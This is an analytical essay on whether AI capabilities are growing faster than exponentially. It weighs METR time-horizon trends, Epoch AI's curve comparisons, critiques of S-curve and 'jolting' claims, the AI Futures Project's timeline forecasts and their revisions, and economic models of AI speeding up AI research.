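Marcus gives several reasons for calm. Mythos was not far above trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers more than software. He attributes much of the recent improvement to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checks, rather than to larger models. He also argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that there was plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at success rates of 80% or 95%.

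The argument about tools is the most relevant to the shape of growth. If companies added a useful tool they had previously lacked, horizons would rise once, a real gain for users, and then grow at the old rate. But Marcus offers no measurement that separates the effect of the tools from that of the models, so this remains a plausible guess. The objection about reliability matters less here because METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

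A rival explanation is that Mythos belongs to a steeper trend that public releases only partly reveal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says the public models alone can be read as showing a single step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, but thinks this account fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR has studied inside the company whether AI-assisted research is causing the faster pace. If Mythos was a single step, later models should improve at the old pace from a higher level, whereas on a steeper trend they should keep moving further above the old trend.

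### One drop in the doubling time, or many

In November 2026 METR changed its tasks again. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's three headline figures (7 months, then about 4, then 3.6) make the doubling time appear to keep shrinking. So do the three figures from January (196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024).

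A single change of pace would produce the same pattern. If horizons doubled every 7 months until January 2024 and every 3.5 months from then until January 2026, the average doubling time would be 5.4 months counting from 2019, 4.2 months from 2023 and 3.5 months from 2024. The average falls because a later starting point leaves out more of the slow period.

The latest fall in the doubling time, from 4.3 months (131 days) to 3.6, is also weak evidence of a further speed-up. This drop of about 16% is smaller than the 21% drop that new tasks alone produced in January.

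Periods that don't overlap make a better comparison. Lee lists METR's horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On these figures, the horizon doubled every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to o1, every 3.7 months from o1 to GPT-5, and every 3 months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. The drop from 6.2 to 3.7 months is large, but the drop from 3.7 to 3 would disappear if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 9 hours, which is well within the estimate's confidence interval.

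The November figure does rule out rapid acceleration. If the doubling time had been 4 months in January 2024 and each doubling had then taken 10% less time than the one before, horizons would have doubled 18 times by November 2026, once every 1.9 months on average, and the next doubling would take less than three weeks. METR has found nothing like that, but if each doubling had taken only 3% less time, the average would have been 3.5 months, which is practically the same as METR's figure. So the pace may still be increasing, but too slowly for this kind of measurement to detect.

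There is also reason to expect the pace to fall back. The speed-up coincided with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. When reinforcement learning was a small part of training costs, companies could increase spending on it many times over in a year. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. On this account, the years after 2024 were a period of unusually quick gains from a new method. But there was no sign of a slowdown as of November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months.

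### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The April 2026 study in which Epoch AI tested eight curves against later data is more formal, and does not rely on METR's tasks alone. It used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, which combines results from competition problems and FrontierMath
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

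The eight curves, ordered from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, were a single straight line; separate lines for reasoning models and ordinary ones; a line with at most one break, which the software located; a line whose slope rises very slowly; a quadratic; a power law; an exponential; and a hyperbola. The study used the logarithm of the time horizon, so any curve that bends upward means the horizon in hours grows faster than exponentially.

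The first predictions used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the Epoch index, and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI mainly tested predictions at six months, but also checked them for the next model and at 3, 9 and 12 months. To avoid mistaking a burst of releases for faster progress, the researchers prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record, another kept only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two tracked the best available score each day. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

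Progress had sped up on the Epoch index, the time horizon and mathematics. Separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted these three best overall. Reasoning models started above the trend for ordinary models and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit it best.

If the two lines are right, the growth rate rose once, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and has been steady since. But several curves that keep bending upward predicted almost as well. Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out one data point or one block of days each time, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. On each measure, several of the accelerating curves met that threshold, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

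A single speedup is hard to distinguish from steady acceleration in a short record. For example, an index might rise by 8 points a year for eighteen months and then by 15 points a year for another eighteen, which is close to what the Epoch index did. The quadratic that best fits these three years is never more than one point away from the index, and the scatter among real models could easily hide a gap that small. If both trends continue, they are nearly 3 points apart six months later and almost 16 apart after two years. At 5 points per doubling, the two-year gap is about a ninefold difference in the time horizon.

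The comparison also slightly favors the two lines, because the researchers already knew which models were reasoning models, whereas the quadratic and hyperbola were fitted to the scores alone. The label "reasoning" is also approximate. In the same few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning and let models do more computation while answering, and the study cannot separate these causes. This matters because they may stop producing gains at different times.

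### An S-curve past its midpoint

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reached the opposite conclusion using METR's own data. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that set records between GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth in hours stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before their February 2026 paper.

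Their curve fitted the 15 models far better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours their curve, because they chose it to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5 counts about 650 times as much as a 10% error on the first GPT-4, so the result depends almost entirely on a handful of recent models. On a linear scale, those models did lie close to a straight line, as the middle of an S-curve does. Ge and her co-authors acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable, and that they measured both on the data they had used for fitting.

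This particular S-curve is wrong, because models have already passed its ceiling. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July, so the midpoint was roughly 100 minutes and the ceiling a little over 3 hours. Opus 4.5, which METR had put at almost 5 hours in December 2025, was already above that. Opus 4.6 followed in the month of the paper at 12 hours, and the lower bound of its confidence interval is above 5 hours. Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours.

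The paper also models a horizon as the product of two parts, the underlying language model and its reasoning ability, each of which follows its own S-curve. Progress can then look exponential for years because a new technology takes off as an old one levels off. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning. If the first part had more or less levelled off by June 2026, horizons could only about double after that. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would have doubled by late September. METR's November update showed continued exponential growth, which is hard to reconcile with this forecast too, though the update is a weaker test because METR had changed the tasks.

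The three researchers also prove that the product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve saturates, and finally levels off. The growth rate in this idealised version can only fall, so the theorem alone cannot explain the speed-up of 2024. Their fitted model can explain it because the model's reasoning component starts contributing with the first reasoning model.

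The failed forecasts don't refute the remaining claim, that growth will slow if no new technology arrives to take over from reasoning. Ge and her co-authors said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their own fit turned out to be at least as fragile, which also supports METR's reason for not publishing a ceiling.

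### The "jolting" paper

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025), which advocates of faster-than-exponential growth might cite, contains no evidence about real AI systems. Orban proposes that AI capability is going through "jolts", periods when its acceleration is increasing. He tested a method for detecting jolts on simulated records of progress, some exponential, some logistic and some with jolts. The method found 95% of the jolts when there was little noise and 85% when there was a lot, with false alarms in 5% and 15% of cases. Orban states that a test on real data must wait until suitable records exist.

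Orban's definition also differs from the usual one. Orban calls growth superexponential if the third derivative of capability, the rate at which acceleration changes, is positive. Ordinary exponential growth meets that condition, because every derivative of e^(kt) is positive when k is. So does t⁴, which grows more slowly than any exponential. Orban notes that a positive third derivative isn't enough to make doubling times shrink, so even a real jolt in this sense would not show that AI was growing faster than exponentially.

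### Beyond code and mathematics

The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have put a lot of effort into them. If that is why progress sped up, it may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

WeirdML offers some support for this. It is a coding benchmark, so its steady trend suggests that the speed-up did not reach all kinds of programming. Epoch AI attributes the steady trend to recent training not having focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. But the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a real change.

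METR has also applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential growth, but at very different levels. Time horizons in mathematics were close to those for software, while those for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. With a doubling time of 4 months, that gap amounts to about two years. Similar growth rates would mean the weaker fields are following the same path with a delay, but they do not show that growth in those fields sped up in 2024.

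Critics doubt that the software results carry over to real work at all. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that the group of people it timed was too small and unrepresentative. Computers can score every task, none involves working with or against anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. METR accepts much of this. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

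These objections matter more for the level of the time horizon than for its growth rate. If messy work always divided the horizon by ten, the doubling time would not change. It would be longer only if the gap between tidy and messy tasks were widening. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, citing data from inside AI companies. However, OpenAI reports rapid improvement on its own researchers' tasks in *Research acceleration* (2026).

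METR has started to test judgment directly. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

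Even so, models' judgment is improving. METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings only rank models, so they cannot show whether progress is exponential or faster. Matt Putz, a researcher who worked on the update, expects that trends on hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish.

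## Forecasting models that assume faster-than-exponential growth

The benchmark records do not establish whether doubling times are still shrinking, so anyone forecasting when a milestone will arrive has to assume an answer. The best-known forecast that assumes they shrink is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in April 2025. In the story, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the models that made such a date seem plausible.

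The milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The AI doesn't need to be good at choosing what to research.

### From a time horizon to a date

The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate of that horizon was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland thought 6 months would be enough on real projects, but that the equivalent on METR's scale was much longer because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human times come from newcomers. His range was one month to 1,200 years.

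The next step is to count doublings from 15 minutes. It takes about 10 to reach 1.5 months (240 working hours) and about 16 to reach 10 years (20,000 working hours). Both forecasters expected the first doubling to take 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's doubling times of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.

The last choice is the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The table shows when the central estimates reach each required horizon, before any other adjustment.

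| Required 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | Late 2028 | Mid-2027 | 15 months |
| 10 years | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 | 36 months |
| 1,200 years | Late 2033 | Summer 2028 | 63 months |

If doubling times shrink, the required horizon has little effect on the forecast date. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, so any requirement is met by then. Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 delays the forecast by only four months, compared with 31 months if the doubling time is constant.

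The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than the public does. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. This speedup applies whichever curve the forecaster picks, so even the "exponential" option grows faster than exponentially. It is also why Lifland's simulations had a median of August 2027, earlier than either of the dates for his ten-year requirement.

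Lifland put more weight on the other model, which relies less on the assumed curve. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds time for each remaining obstacle, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. His estimates gave a median of December 2028. After allowing for factors the models left out, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. The story's date was therefore earlier than either forecaster's median, although 2027 was among the most likely single years in both models.

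### Whether longer tasks need new skills

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two conceptual reasons to expect doubling times to shrink even without AI doing research. One is that a two-month project may need few skills beyond those a one-month project needs. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) develops this argument. People doing a long project break it into parts, attempt one, and revise the plan when something fails. They use the same planning and error-correcting skills at every level, so an AI that improves at those skills improves at all long tasks together. Getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on specialised knowledge, which is more piecemeal.

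Faster-than-exponential growth may already be happening in some software tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how an AI with a clear specification can write tests, find its own mistakes and keep trying, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. The author believes that 50% horizons on these easy-to-verify tasks are already growing this fast. On many other tasks, AI still makes poor judgements and fails to notice them.

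The argument is much weaker for tasks of a few hours than for tasks of several months. To test it, Lifland estimated how hard various steps would be, then calculated from his answers that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. On those figures, getting from one week to four weeks takes about two-thirds as much progress as getting from one hour to four hours. Getting from one year to four years takes about an eighth as much as getting from one week to four weeks. Lifland expects a substantial effect to begin somewhere between weeks and months. By his judgement, a constant 10% is therefore too aggressive at the horizons that METR has measured.

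The measurements don't support the argument for faster-than-exponential growth either. In Nguyen and Fithian's results, doublings beyond half an hour are harder than those just below it. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves raised the possibility that the trend could also slow if each new horizon required a lot of training on tasks of that length. Such training would be expensive for tasks that take a year.

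### Infinite horizons

The other reason is mathematical. An AI that succeeds on at least 80% of tasks of every length has an infinite 80% horizon. If such an AI arrives on a finite date, its predecessors' horizons must have grown faster than exponentially at some point, because exponential growth can't reach infinity by a finite date. METR made the same argument in its 2025 paper.

Such an AI could solve only the problems that people could solve given enough time. AI Futures Project's *beyond the last horizon* points out that human skill does not usually depend on the length of the task. For example, a good coder can write both short and long programs, and a poor coder can write neither.

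However, an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length may still succeed less than 80% of the time on long ones. The people METR timed also failed more often on longer tasks, and would have had a horizon of only about 90 minutes if METR had graded them like an AI. If people succeeded at 20% of century-long projects and an AI succeeded at 50%, the AI would be clearly superhuman, but its 80% horizon would be finite. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this problem in a footnote and doubted that horizons would ever become infinite.

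By December 2025 the AI Futures Project thought an infinite time horizon more likely than not. One of its reasons was a thought experiment about human coders working at 100 times normal speed, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working and the coders can recognise success, they have an 87% chance of completing the task. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but AI failures often are not. GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt. A much more capable AI might not have such blind spots, but assuming this would presuppose part of the argument's conclusion.

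Even if horizons do become infinite, the argument doesn't show when their growth becomes faster than exponential. They could grow exponentially until shortly before that point, which the AI Futures Project considers conceivable but unlikely. A superhuman coder also may not need an infinite horizon. A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog objected that it only needs a horizon longer than one person could manage in a lifetime. Exponential growth would eventually reach that length too, and at 4.5 months per doubling, horizons reach ten years in 2031. The infinite-horizon argument is a fairly good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but it gives little reason to expect much of it before 2028.

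### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the models. One objection was that the starting horizon doesn't affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink, so an AI's horizon would also become infinite in 45 months if it started at 15 nanoseconds.

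The authors replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the first doubling time. If doublings get easier because the AI is more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Extending their curve backwards puts the 15-nanosecond AI about 160 years behind the 15-minute one. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it makes the forecast depend closely on the first doubling time, which was a compromise between two very different measurements.

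titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past badly. Much of this turned out to be the result of a bug. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and, in Lifland's central case, 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. Halfway between, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this delayed the median by nine months. It also made the faster-than-exponential curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential one fit worse, although the authors admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing.

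Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder in Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the delay came from changes to how the model treats AI-assisted research. Allowing for diminishing returns to research added 13 months, and the bug fix added nine. Making the upward bend more likely at longer horizons added five.

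The two sides still disagree about how useful such a model is. titotal argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or data behind it, and that many different curves fit the same few points. The authors agreed about the curves, but replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to make some guess about AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it gives little reason to believe in a particular curve. In December the authors themselves called the recent speed-up in horizons weak evidence and said they relied more on the conceptual arguments.

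### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025 the group replaced these models with a more detailed one, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model estimates when AI will automate coding, then when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally how quickly AI can improve itself after that. AI reaches the first milestone, the "automated coder", when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

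The new model still assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less than the last, but it measures this in growth in effective compute instead of months. In the central case, each doubling takes 8% less growth than the one before. The median date for a superhuman coder nevertheless moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mostly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it fully automated coding. The group attributed the later date more to this change in the modelling than to any new evidence.

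The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. The table shows the median dates that Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, gave for the arrival of an automated coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to METR's faster trend. They had assumed a current doubling time of 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo cut this to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

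By August the group no longer wanted to depend on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed strongly about how far the trend would bend, which could change the forecast date enormously. The 2025 model had the same two weaknesses.

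They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they subtracted 1 and assumed the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028. The full model allows growth to speed up somewhat as AI automates more tasks.

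The required level matters much less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's central value, adds only three or four months. Going from the bottom to the top of Lifland's original range for time horizons added more than five years at a constant doubling time.

But the present level of uplift is very uncertain. The same calculation would give 2029 if uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, and 2030 if it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound. The doubling time is uncertain too. It draws on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The AI Futures Project notes that the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so the two are not strictly comparable. The group corrected for an unusually strong new model and chose a slower doubling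 time than the surveys implied, partly in deference to other researchers.

A third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's run-rate revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the group extended that relationship to the revenue it thought an automated coder would bring. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, which weakens the method.

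All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and each feeds into the same model of research and computing power. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The forecasts were also very wide: Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

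### The November 2026 update

The largest revision came three months later, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

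All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Much of this forecast doesn't depend on continued acceleration. A simple extrapolation of AI's research judgement, which holds progress at its recent pace, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's reported levels of automation gives late 2027, and an exponential trend in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The full model, which adds further speed-ups from automation, gives February 2027 if it must match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The date moves later if the model must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because growth from 1.2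 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most simulations that reach 1.7.

So a forecaster can arrive at a 2027 date by accepting that the pace has risen, without assuming that it will keep rising. The date depends heavily on METR's estimate, which had a range of 1.3 to 3. The group published quickly and said it had no firm explanation for its model's earlier failure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

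### The forecasts against the record

Lifland and Jurkovic's central growth rates can be checked against METR's later results. They forecast 80% horizons but assumed that 50% horizons, which make up most of METR's published estimates, double at about the same pace. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of one hour in February 2025 and leaves out any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

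| Model | Constant 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours (2–8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.3 hours | 7.7 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8.6 hours | 11.6 hours | About 16 hours |

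Measured horizons have been longer than either curve predicted. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks in January 2026, since its earlier estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were very close to the forecast. This is a good result for a forecast that many people considered extreme, but it provides almost no evidence for shrinking doubling times, because the two curves have so far differed by much less than the margin of error. For December 2026 they predict about 30 and 83 hours, but METR can't reliably measure horizons that long with the new tasks.

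The chart published with *AI 2027* was more aggressive, showing AI completing tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. This curve did not come from the model, and the AI Futures Project later found a bug in it that exaggerated growth in 2025. If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will not reach even one working year until about May 2028. The chart's date looks too early unless growth speeds up considerably or unreleased models are far ahead.

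The group has also graded *AI 2027* as a whole by comparing its predictions about revenue, uplift and other matters with events. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August at 70–90%. In November it concluded that the speed-up from AI-assisted research was five months ahead of the story. Naam, using a different measure, argues that between June and October the length of real research tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the story predicted.

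Other forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Specialists also underestimated AI's effect on research. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

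These errors show that most people assumed too slow a pace, but not that they assumed the wrong curve. Someone who expected exponential growth at too low a rate would have underestimated growth, as would someone who expected linear growth.

A correct date also would not show whether growth was faster than exponential. If a superhuman coder arrives in spring 2028, that will fit Lifland's shrinking doubling times and ten-year requirement, but it will fit a constant doubling time of 3.7 months and Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months equally well. If none has arrived by 2030, growth might still have been faster than exponential, because the milestone might have needed abilities that METR's tasks do not test. The group's dates moved from 2027 to 2032 and back towards 2027, while its central estimate of how much easier each doubling gets changed only from 10% to 8%.

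Successive doubling times are a more direct test of whether growth is faster than exponential. *Timelines Forecast* includes a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time horizon should now be doubling every 2.3 months, and about every five weeks by the end of 2027. If the growth rate instead rose only once, around 2024, the doubling time will still be between three and four months then.

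## How AI that speeds up AI research could raise the growth rate

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at intellectual work could design even better machines, because designing machines is intellectual work. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Most people who expect AI's growth rate to keep rising rely on some version of the argument that better AI speeds up AI research. This argument is incomplete, because progress could still slow as AI improves if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Economists already had an equation for comparing the effect of better research tools with the effect of harder problems.

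### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed set of chips can do with it. If a new algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an equally good AI, A doubles. Let L be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = L^a / A^b

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. With b = 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

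While people do the research, A can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if L grows too. The two effects balance when A grows a/b times as fast as L. The ratio a/b is called the returns to research, or r, and it is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a − b). As A rises, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, making growth faster than exponential, and falls if r is below 1.

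The table shows what happens if b is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 6 months.

| | a = 0.6 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling | About 7% shorter than the last | Constant | About 7% longer than the last |
| First three doublings | 6, 5.6 and 5.2 months | 6, 6 and 6 months | 6, 6.4 and 6.9 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |
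| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

With a = 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. The first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes about 0.933 times as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to 6/(1 − 0.933), and A would become infinite after about 90 months. With a = 0.4, each doubling divides the growth rate by 1.07, and A never becomes infinite. After two years, the two paths are still less than one doubling apart, a gap that would be hard to see in noisy data.

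r determines whether doubling times shrink, but not how quickly. If a is 1 and b is 0.83, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 11% less time than the last and the total is only 55 months.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

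| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last row is the simplest example of the method. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so the estimate is 28 / 7 = 4. Eth and Davidson warn that this estimate is especially rough. They consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant to modern AI, and its range includes values above and below 1.

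Eth and Davidson also think these figures are too low for AI as a whole. The figures mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run and entirely new capabilities, either of which might double r. Including them brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers had more chips each year in the period these data cover, and the extra chips may explain some of the software improvement. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

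That range is almost centred on the threshold. In their version of the equation, which ignores duplicated work, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5. The evidence therefore makes faster-than-exponential growth plausible but doesn't show that it is likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence that software alone could drive an explosion preliminary, but argues that the stakes are high enough for governments to prepare urgently.

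Estimates from human research may also not apply to AI researchers. Davidson and a co-author defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in *rebooting the singularity*, and a commenter objected that copies of an AI are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. One author replied that a company hiring more people has to accept progressively less able ones, while every copy of a talented engineer would be as good as the original and could retrain. The commenter answered that a company made up of such copies would share all of one person's blind spots and be "a literal groupthink factory". Both positions are reasonable, and they amount to a disagreement about whether *a* in the equation would be lower or higher for AI than for people.

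Progress could be fast even if r were below 1. When AI first automates research, the available effort might jump to the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that this could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. If the first doubling then took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in under a year without new chips, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

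### The strength of the loop in 2026

More recently, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or chips. From the productivity gains that engineers report, they estimated that the actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents arrived.

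With the index rising 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by 3.6 annually, while a 15% gain would multiply it by eight. The loop was therefore well short of the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues stress that the figure has been rising and that they cannot rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, used the same model and concluded that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A shortfall of 9% against 15% is much smaller. The two estimates were made in the same month with the same model, so such a wide gap suggests that nobody yet knows the inputs well. Both estimates came before METR's November report on Anthropic, which found that AI had a larger effect on research than most outsiders had expected.

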